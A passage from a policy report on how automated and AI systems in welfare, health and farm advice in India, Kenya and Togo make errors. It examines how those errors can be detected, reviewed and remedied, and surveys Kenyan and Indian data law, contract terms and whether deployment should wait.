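Evidence from Brazil also suggests that audits deter theft better than they improve services. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that raising the annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption by about 10 points. They found no effect on the quality of health services or on whether recipients of a cash benefit were eligible for it, and they think this may be because penalties are weaker in those areas. Wrongful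 refusals seem closer to these problems than to theft, since officials seldom profit from them or face punishment for them.

### Screening logs with a language model

A chatbot or transaction service leaves a written record of everything it does, usually far more than staff can read. A language model could read every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a person. This would help most in languages that few reviewers speak, but models often perform worst in those languages because there is less text and recorded speech to train them on.

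There is little direct evidence on how well this works. None of the seven deployments appears to have published a test of such a screener in a language like Gikuyu or Telugu. The nearest evidence, from Kenya, is mixed. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, a language model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but it overstated the tool's benefit, and the clinical notes didn't test it in low-resource languages. Collis and colleagues also reported problems translating Gikuyu speech in 2026, which is another reason for caution.

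A screener that reads the chatbot's own English translation would miss such errors, because the English answer could still fit the English question. Some reviewers therefore need to listen to the farmer's original recording and the spoken reply.

Reviewers should also read conversations that the screener did not flag. Suppose it flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read 300 of those and find 90 harmful answers, which suggests about 600 among all the flagged conversations. They then read 300 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. By the same rule of three, up to about 980 harmful answers could still be among them. The screener could therefore be catching anywhere from 38% of the harmful answers (600 out of 1,580) to all of them. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and still found nothing harmful, the lower figure would rise to about 86%.

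Staff can also test the screener with less work by planting known errors. They could take 200 correct answers in each language, change a dose or remove a "not" in each, and count how many the screener catches. Suppose it catches 180 in English but only 110 in Gikuyu. If it then finds 110 real errors in a month of Gikuyu conversations, the true number is probably closer to 200. That estimate assumes real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be optimistic because staff can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

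Staff have to run the test separately for each language. If most conversations are in English, the overall catch rate could look excellent while the screener misses nearly half the errors in Gikuyu. They should also repeat the test whenever the developer changes the chatbot or the screener. Using a different model for the screener than for the chatbot may help, since a model could miss mistakes it would make itself.

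### People the calls miss

Phone surveys, like Togo's phone model, leave out people without phones. Telangana had no phone number for 39% of its landholders. In areas without monitoring, 72% of these farmers cashed their cheques, compared with 90% of those with a listed number. A phone-only survey would have made the scheme look more successful than it was. Fifty home visits to people without numbers would be enough to notice a gap that large.

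Monitoring by phone doesn't necessarily make officials neglect people without phones. Payments before the monsoon rose by about as much among farmers without a listed phone number as among those with one, even though officers could see which farmers the call centre might reach.

Many people with phones don't answer either. The call centre completed interviews with only 48% of the farmers it tried, even after redialling up to five times. At that rate, a department would need to try about 630 numbers to complete 300 interviews. If 8% of those who answered had been wrongly refused, and 16% of those who didn't answer, the true rate would be about 12%. That is above the 5% to 11% interval, which allows only for chance, not for the people who didn't answer.

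Others will answer but not honestly, perhaps because they fear losing future aid, as the mother in South Kivu did. In Indonesia, Olken gave villagers anonymous comment forms about the road projects. The forms reduced missing money only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did it, the comments were more favourable and the losses didn't fall, which suggests that the heads gave the forms to their supporters. A survey of ration shops should likewise not let dealers choose the customers. The callers could work for an auditor or a university and keep people's names from the department, unless someone asks them to pass on a case.

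### Findings nobody has to act on

Muralidharan and colleagues caution that better measurement improves services only when politicians want them to improve. Telangana's government had a strong reason to get cheques to farmers, since it was launching an expensive new scheme shortly before an election. It had much less reason to look for families it had wrongly denied food, because finding them would raise spending and embarrass the department.

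As a partial safeguard, a department can decide how it will respond to a bad result before anyone collects the data. Lot quality assurance sampling already requires managers to set the pass mark in advance. A department could go further and publish a rule that if at least seven of 76 sampled cancellations in a district are wrong, it will require a home visit before cancelling any more cards there. Officials could still ignore the rule, but the public would be able to see that they had.

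## How wrong decisions were reversed, and who answered for them

An agency can admit an error and still offer no remedy to the person harmed. Telangana's officials accepted that Bismillah Bee's family didn't own the car that state records listed as theirs, then refused her a ration card for another reason. The table compares what the seven deployments offered people affected by a mistake.

| Deployment | Did the agency give notice and a reason? | Who had to prove the error? | Did the service continue meanwhile? | Who could change the system? | Who bore the cost? |
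|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana's record matching | Rarely for cancelled cards; sometimes for refused applications | The family | No | The state and its supplier | Families |
| India's identity checks for food | People saw the scan fail, but seldom learned why | The person, by trying again or updating Aadhaar | Only if a dealer or worker bent the rules | State governments and the central ministry | Families and some workers |
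| Togo's phone model | No | The applicant, who couldn't see a score | Payments had never started | The government and the researchers | Applicants |
| Kenya's health premiums | It gave the price but not the reason | The family | Only if the family paid | The health authority and its suppliers | Families |
| AI Consult | The clinician saw a reason | Nobody; the clinician could overrule it | Yes | Penda | Patients |
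| Farmer.Chat | Apparently not | The farmer | Yes | Digital Green | Farmers |
| Mana Mitra | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The state, within WhatsApp's rules | Unclear |

Wrong decisions were corrected fastest when someone with the authority to overrule the system was present. A clinician who disagrees with AI Consult can reject its advice in seconds without proving anything. Correction was slowest when a citizen had to disprove a government record. A family can't easily prove that it doesn't own a car, and Bee proved it only because a charity traced the real owner.

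There appears to be no public record of an official losing a post or a supplier paying compensation over a wrong decision in any of the seven. Bee's old card was worth up to about 470 rupees a month, the difference between the market price of 12 kilograms of rice and what her family paid. Over seven years that comes to more than 39,000 rupees, and there is no report of the state offering to repay it.

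GiveDirectly did promise to repay the Congolese families whose aid its staff had stolen. Unlike Telangana, it knew which families it owed and how much.

### One family, or everyone with the same fault

Correcting Bee's record would help one household. But if the software linked her husband to the car because his name was similar to the owner's and the vehicle record had no date of birth, it would have made the same kind of match for other people. Somebody could search the logs for every match with that weakness, restore those families' cards while officials check the matches, and repay what the state owes. The search takes about as much work for ten families as for ten thousand, so one complaint could help thousands of people who never complained.

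Reviewing every affected case works only if records show which cases those are. Jharkhand has a list of the 144,161 ration cards it deleted, so it could review them all. Kenya's health authority, SHA, has a harder problem because when two families give identical answers, its records don't show which one is overpaying. SHA would have to lower the premium for both or ask each family what it lives on. It could hear individual appeals for years without fixing the cause.

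The Supreme Court's order to Telangana was a rare attempt at a remedy for everyone, but the state reported results for families who had applied for a review.

### People who never complain

People can complain only if they know a decision was made, know whom to tell, and can afford the trip or the call. They also have to believe that complaining won't make things worse. Togo never told applicants that it had refused them, Preeti in Bihar didn't know about the helpline, and the mother in South Kivu feared losing future aid.

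The people who get through are therefore likely to be better connected than those who don't, and often have a charity helping them. This weakens the argument that Kenya could safely overcharge the poor because they would appeal.

Departments could treat an unusually low number of complaints as a reason to visit a district. If two districts each refuse 5,000 people, and one receives 200 complaints while the other receives 2, officials should visit the second district first. Outsiders could make the same comparison if governments published the figures. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) calls for the state to publish how often the face check in India's nutrition programme leads to a refusal and how disputes end.

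### Who carries the risk during a dispute

Agencies can also write rules that protect people who never complain. The most direct rule is to keep paying them until an official has reviewed their case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 10,000 households as ineligible for a benefit of 1,000 rupees a month. Officials need three months to review them, and 7,000 really are ineligible. If the state stops payments without waiting for the review, a quarter of the 3,000 eligible households appeal, and they win after three months.

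| Over the first year | Pay until the review | Stop now, restore on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to ineligible households | 21 million rupees | 0 |
| Withheld from eligible households in the first three months | 0 | 9 million |
| Withheld in the next nine months from eligible households that didn't appeal | 0 | 20.25 million |

Over three months, stopping payments looks cheaper because it avoids wasting 21 million rupees and withholds 9 million from eligible families. Continuing payments is still the better policy if a rupee withheld from an eligible family does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a rupee paid by mistake (21 / 9), which is plausible for a family that skips meals. That threshold rises to 9 if only 10% of flags are wrong and falls to 1.5 if 40% are, so a department that has never measured its error rate can't know which policy does less harm.

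Over a year, stopping payments does more harm even if every rupee is weighted equally, because 2,250 eligible households never appeal. Back pay would return 2.25 million rupees to the families that won their appeals and nothing to the rest.

The choice also determines who suffers when officials are slow. If payments continue, the treasury has a financial reason to hire reviewers, because each month of delay wastes 7 million rupees. It loses that reason if payments have stopped, because each month of delay then saves it 10 million rupees.

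If payments continue during a dispute, ineligible people could prolong it to collect another payment, and a state that tries to recover the money may push a poor family into debt. A programme with a fixed budget might have to turn others away. The rule also doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. They would need something like a provisional card if officials miss a deadline, which would have helped Bee during her four-year wait.

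Another option is to let software approve people but not refuse them. Most applicants would get a fast answer, and the few staff could concentrate on the rest. After a false match, an official would have to make a trip, but the family would not lose its food. However, people would learn what gets them approved, and nobody would notice wrong approvals unless the agency checked a sample. The option also suits some programmes badly. Togo had money for only a fraction of those who registered, so it had to turn most people away, and reviewing each of roughly 381,000 unpaid registrations would have defeated the purpose of an emergency programme. SHA could adapt the idea by letting its model lower a standard premium but never raise it, though better-off informal workers would then pay less than their share.

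A state could also require the agency to prove that someone is ineligible. This makes most sense when the agency relies on a record that only it can see. Telangana could have shown Bee the registration number and the owner's address, which would have exposed the mistake in minutes. But some facts are known only to the family. A trader can hide cash income from any inspector, and an agency with few inspectors would lose many cases it ought to win. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to show its record and the family to sign a statement about its income. Officials would then check a random sample of these statements.

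Finally, a local official could be allowed to override the system. A nutrition worker who has known a woman for years can recognise her without a face scan and hand over the food that day. But local power invites favouritism and theft, as Kenya's old insurance lists showed. Andhra Pradesh's smartcards cut leakage while still allowing manual payments, which suggests that overrides needn't ruin a programme.

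Overrides could last one month and require a written reason, and an auditor could phone some of the people they helped. Supervisors would have to accept that some overrides are right, because a worker who expects to be punished for one will send the next woman home without help.

### Kenya's rules on automated decisions

Section 35 of Kenya's 2019 *Data Protection Act*, as published by Kenya Law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has consented to it, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

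Whoever makes such a decision must tell the person in writing that software made it. They can then ask for it to be reconsidered, or for a new decision that doesn't rely on software alone, and the agency must write back with the outcome. As worded, these duties apply even when an exception allows the automated decision. The only deadline the section sets is "a reasonable period of time".

In July 2026 the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, issued its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers insurance, healthcare and access to public services, among other areas. The regulator expects anyone who contests a decision to get a meaningful explanation, and the human who reviews the decision to have the authority to reverse it. In one of the guidance's examples, a public hospital uses AI to rank patients for specialist treatment and automatically defers those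 ranked low. The hospital breaks the law because it neither tells these patients about the AI nor offers them a human review.

SHA's premiums look like a close parallel. The regulator treats predictions about a person as her personal data, so a family should be able to ask SHA what income the model predicted and how the model reached that figure. If no human looked at Florence Atieno's appeal before the automated line rejected it without giving a reason, SHA fell short of the standard in the guidance, and probably of section 35 too.

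The section gives less protection to people who receive advice. A clinician decides what to do with an alert from AI Consult, and a farmer decides whether to spray, so neither decision is solely automated. An agency might try to exploit this gap by having an official click "approve" on every decision, but the regulator defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and a reflexive click would hardly count as that.

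The Act also broadly exempts processing that is necessary for "national security or public interest". A welfare agency could claim that almost anything it does is in the public interest. If it did, it would still have to keep its data accurate and secure, but it might escape the duties to notify people and reconsider decisions. The regulator evidently reads the exemption more narrowly, since its guidance applies the Act to benefits assessment. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, which contain the more specific duties to prevent errors and discrimination in automated decisions, don't apply to civil registration bodies.

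The Data Commissioner has strong investigative powers on paper. She can demand documents and sworn statements, access computer records, and search premises with a warrant. People can complain orally, which helps those who can't write. She has 90 days to conclude a case, and an agency that ignores her enforcement notice commits an offence. Anyone harmed by a breach can claim compensation, including for distress, mainly from the organisation that decided how to use the data. A supplier is liable only if it broke its own duties under the Act or departed from its instructions.

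The fines are small, capped at KSh 5 million or, for a business, 1% of annual turnover, "whichever is lower". A company with a turnover of KSh 10 billion would therefore face at most KSh 5 million, even though 1% of its turnover is KSh 100 million. A fine of KSh 5 million would be about 0.005% of the value of SHA's digital contract.

The Act is more powerful before a launch. It requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of data. According to Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan legal organisation, the High Court quashed the rollout of a national digital identity card, the Huduma Card, because the state hadn't done this assessment. A court that stops a launch helps everyone the system would have reached, without any of them having to discover an error. An agency can meet the requirement with a poor assessment, but people can still challenge that document.

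A Kenyan bill published in February 2026 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with the power to register AI systems, audit them and investigate complaints (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). A Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive out small local developers (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). By early December, the committee was advising the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). The worry about start-ups is fair, but it is a weak reason to exempt a government agency that sets premiums for millions of people.

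### India's rules, and the state's way out of them

India has no equivalent of section 35. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people see and correct their data and complain about how an organisation handles it, but does not list a right to demand a human decision or an explanation of an automated one.

The rights to see and correct data may not apply to welfare decisions either, because they cover only data that a person has agreed to let an organisation use. A government can decide on benefits without new consent if the person once agreed to such use, or if the data comes from a state database that the central government has listed. In the second case, a family like Bee's might have no right under the Act to see or correct the vehicle record used against it.

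The Act does require organisations to ensure that data is complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. That duty is directly relevant to the Telangana case. For benefits, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require only "reasonable efforts". The Rules also require state bodies to tell people that their data is being used and to give a contact who can answer questions. Certain large organisations must check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, but the central government chooses which organisations this covers, and it is unclear whether a state food department will be among them.

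Most of the Act's duties and rights, including the duty of accuracy, don't apply when somebody processes data to prevent or detect an offence or any other breach of the law. A state could argue that this exemption covers software that looks for false ration claims. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, points out that no official has to show that the processing is necessary.

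The central government can also exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. The Data Protection Board would then have no power to hear complaints about that body, as Economic Laws Practice's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) explains. A citizen's only recourse would be to petition a High Court or the Supreme Court. The law firm adds that the central government appoints the Board's members and can remove them, so the Board might hesitate to check the government even where it has jurisdiction.

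Little of this is in force yet. The main rights and duties begin in May 2027, and Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the Board still had no members on 14 November 2026. One part of the Act took effect in November 2025, 18 months before those rights are due to begin. It restricts what people can obtain under the Right to Information Act, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025). Officials can now withhold anything that relates to personal information without applying the public-interest test that used to be part of this exemption. A transparency activist, Venkatesh Nayak, has challenged this change and several of the data protection Act's exemptions in the Supreme Court, which has yet to rule.

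A family that has lost its grain ration may do better under food law, where it need only show that it is entitled to food. The National Food Security Act requires every state to run a complaints system, such as a helpline (lawx.in's *Section 14 of The National Food Security Act, 2013* (2013)), and every district to have an officer to enforce people's entitlements (lawx.in's *Section 15 of The National Food Security Act, 2013* (2013)). These officers would be well placed to order a home visit or restore a card. Yet the Telangana families whose cases are best documented got their help from charities and courts, which suggests that the officers were hard to find or persuade.

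### What other outside bodies can compel

Courts have the strongest powers, since they can restore a benefit, order a review of thousands of cases or stop a system altogether, but they depend on the agency to carry out their orders. Maher Bee still had to wait for a ration card after she won her case in the Telangana High Court. Judges are also more comfortable with procedure than with software. They can ask whether a family got notice and a hearing without understanding how a match score works, which may be why successful challenges in both countries have mostly been about procedure.

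Ombudsmen and auditors are better at obtaining information than at reversing decisions. Kenya's Ombudsman got SHA to answer the journalists, though the answer left out the formula's weights, and the Auditor-General exposed the terms of SHA's contract. Neither can directly lower a family's premium. Their work is most useful when a body with stronger powers, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, acts on it.

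Donors and development banks could release money for a benefits system in stages, each conditional on a published error rate and a working appeals process. This gives them a lot of leverage in a country that can't fund the system itself, but they lose most of it once the system is running. Cutting off the money then punishes recipients for failures that aren't theirs, as it did when GiveDirectly suspended payments in South Kivu. Donors also want their projects to succeed, which may make them reluctant to withhold money. And when a foreign funder dictates welfare rules to an elected government, there is a fair question about its democratic legitimacy.

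Some development banks have complaint offices. The World Bank's Inspection Panel takes complaints from two or more people who believe that a project the bank finances has harmed them, or is likely to, because the bank broke its own policies. The panel investigates the bank and reports to its board. It can't order a government to restore anyone's benefit, but its findings can lead the bank to agree changes with the borrower. Togo's plans for its social registry involve World Bank money, so families whom the registry wrongly excludes might be able to complain to the panel. They would have to learn that the bank was involved, find others in the same position and link their exclusion to a breach of bank policy. Few people could do this without help from a charity.

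### Contract terms that make correction possible

A regulator or court can order an agency to fix its software, but the agency may not be able to comply if its supplier controls the code and records. The agency has to secure the ability to comply in the contract before it signs.

| Term | What the agency could do | Why it matters in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | See what the software did and find everyone affected by the same fault | Penda's early logs didn't show whether a clinician had seen the alerts about a baby who died |
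| The right to test | Run its own test cases, let outsiders do so and publish the results | Telangana's IT department cited its supplier's rights when it refused to release the code |
| Notice of model changes | Repeat the tests before a new version reaches citizens | A clinic could replace AI Consult's language model without any new safety review |
| Exit | Take its data, rules and records to another supplier | Kenya's contract bars the government from using SHA's system to build a competing one |

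The agency should keep logs for as long as people can appeal. India's new rules generally require organisations to keep them for at least a year. Bee waited more than four years for a decision, so a supplier that kept logs for only a year could have deleted the evidence before she knew she needed it.

Kenya's regulator already expects a written agreement with any AI supplier that processes data on an agency's behalf. The supplier must follow the agency's instructions, help it respond when people exercise their rights, and return or delete the data when the contract ends. Those terms protect privacy and make it somewhat easier for the agency to leave the supplier, but they don't clearly give it a right to test the model or to get advance notice of new versions.

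Suppliers may charge more for these terms or refuse them. A clinic network has little bargaining power over OpenAI, and Andhra Pradesh, which launched its service with free help from Meta, may have been unable to make demands. Several governments buying together would have more bargaining power, as would a donor that made the terms a condition of its grant. The right to test is also of little use to an agency that has nobody able to run the tests.

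SHA's suppliers earn more when premiums are higher. A contract could instead hold back part of the fee until an independent sample shows an error rate below an agreed limit.

### Whether deployment should wait

Few of these protections exist in full in any of the seven cases. Some people conclude that governments should hold off until they do. Kishwar and Goyal, who write about India's face checks, want the state to create offline ways to collect food and explicit legal remedies before it fully enforces the technology. Until then, they would keep face recognition optional and suspend it wherever it shuts out people in need. Liang, Sheng and colleagues lend this view some support in a chapter for the United Nations Development Programme, in *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services*. They warn that citizens, and even officials, may struggle to understand or challenge an AI system's decisions,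 and they cite people who lost benefits when Aadhaar checks failed.

Scale makes the argument stronger. A bad threshold harms people across a whole state on the same day, and every office gives them the same answer, whereas a biased inspector harms people in one district and a neighbouring inspector may be fairer.

The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* argues that AI is most valuable in poorer countries because an extra hour of a teacher's or clinician's attention is worth most there. It cites gains in English of 0.23 standard deviations among Nigerian pupils who spent 13 hours with an AI tutor, and of 0.37 in maths among Ghanaian pupils who had 30 hours. Automated voice advice by phone increased Indian rice farmers' harvests by 4.1%, and by 9.4% where rainfall was excessive. The think tank acknowledges that some of the pupils got extra lessons, which tend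 to help with or without AI, and that an early study of AI in real clinics found limited benefit.

Human officials aren't a safe default either. Before Jharkhand had any scanners, a fifth of the value of its grain never reached households. If a village chief leaves a family off a list for backing the wrong candidate, that family has no better recourse than one that an algorithm refuses.

Waiting for oversight institutions before deploying agents could also take a very long time. India passed its data protection law in 2023 and more than three years later had not appointed any members of the Data Protection Board. A farmer with no adviser would be waiting for an institution that may never do much for her. But deploying without these institutions doesn't build them either. Telangana has used its software since 2016 and still hasn't published an error rate.

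The two sides are mostly discussing different systems. The Center for Global Development's examples are tutors and advisers, which offer new help that pupils and farmers go without if a government delays. Kishwar and Goyal are writing about a check that a woman must pass to get food she was already receiving. If a government delays that check, she keeps eating, but any theft it would have prevented continues. So the case for waiting is much stronger for systems that can take something away, particularly when nobody has shown how much theft they stop.

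A government can test those systems before fully enforcing them. India's nutrition ministry let workers skip its face check for months before making it compulsory. During that time, it could have counted how often the scan failed for women the workers knew, without sending any of them home. If it did, it hasn't published the result.
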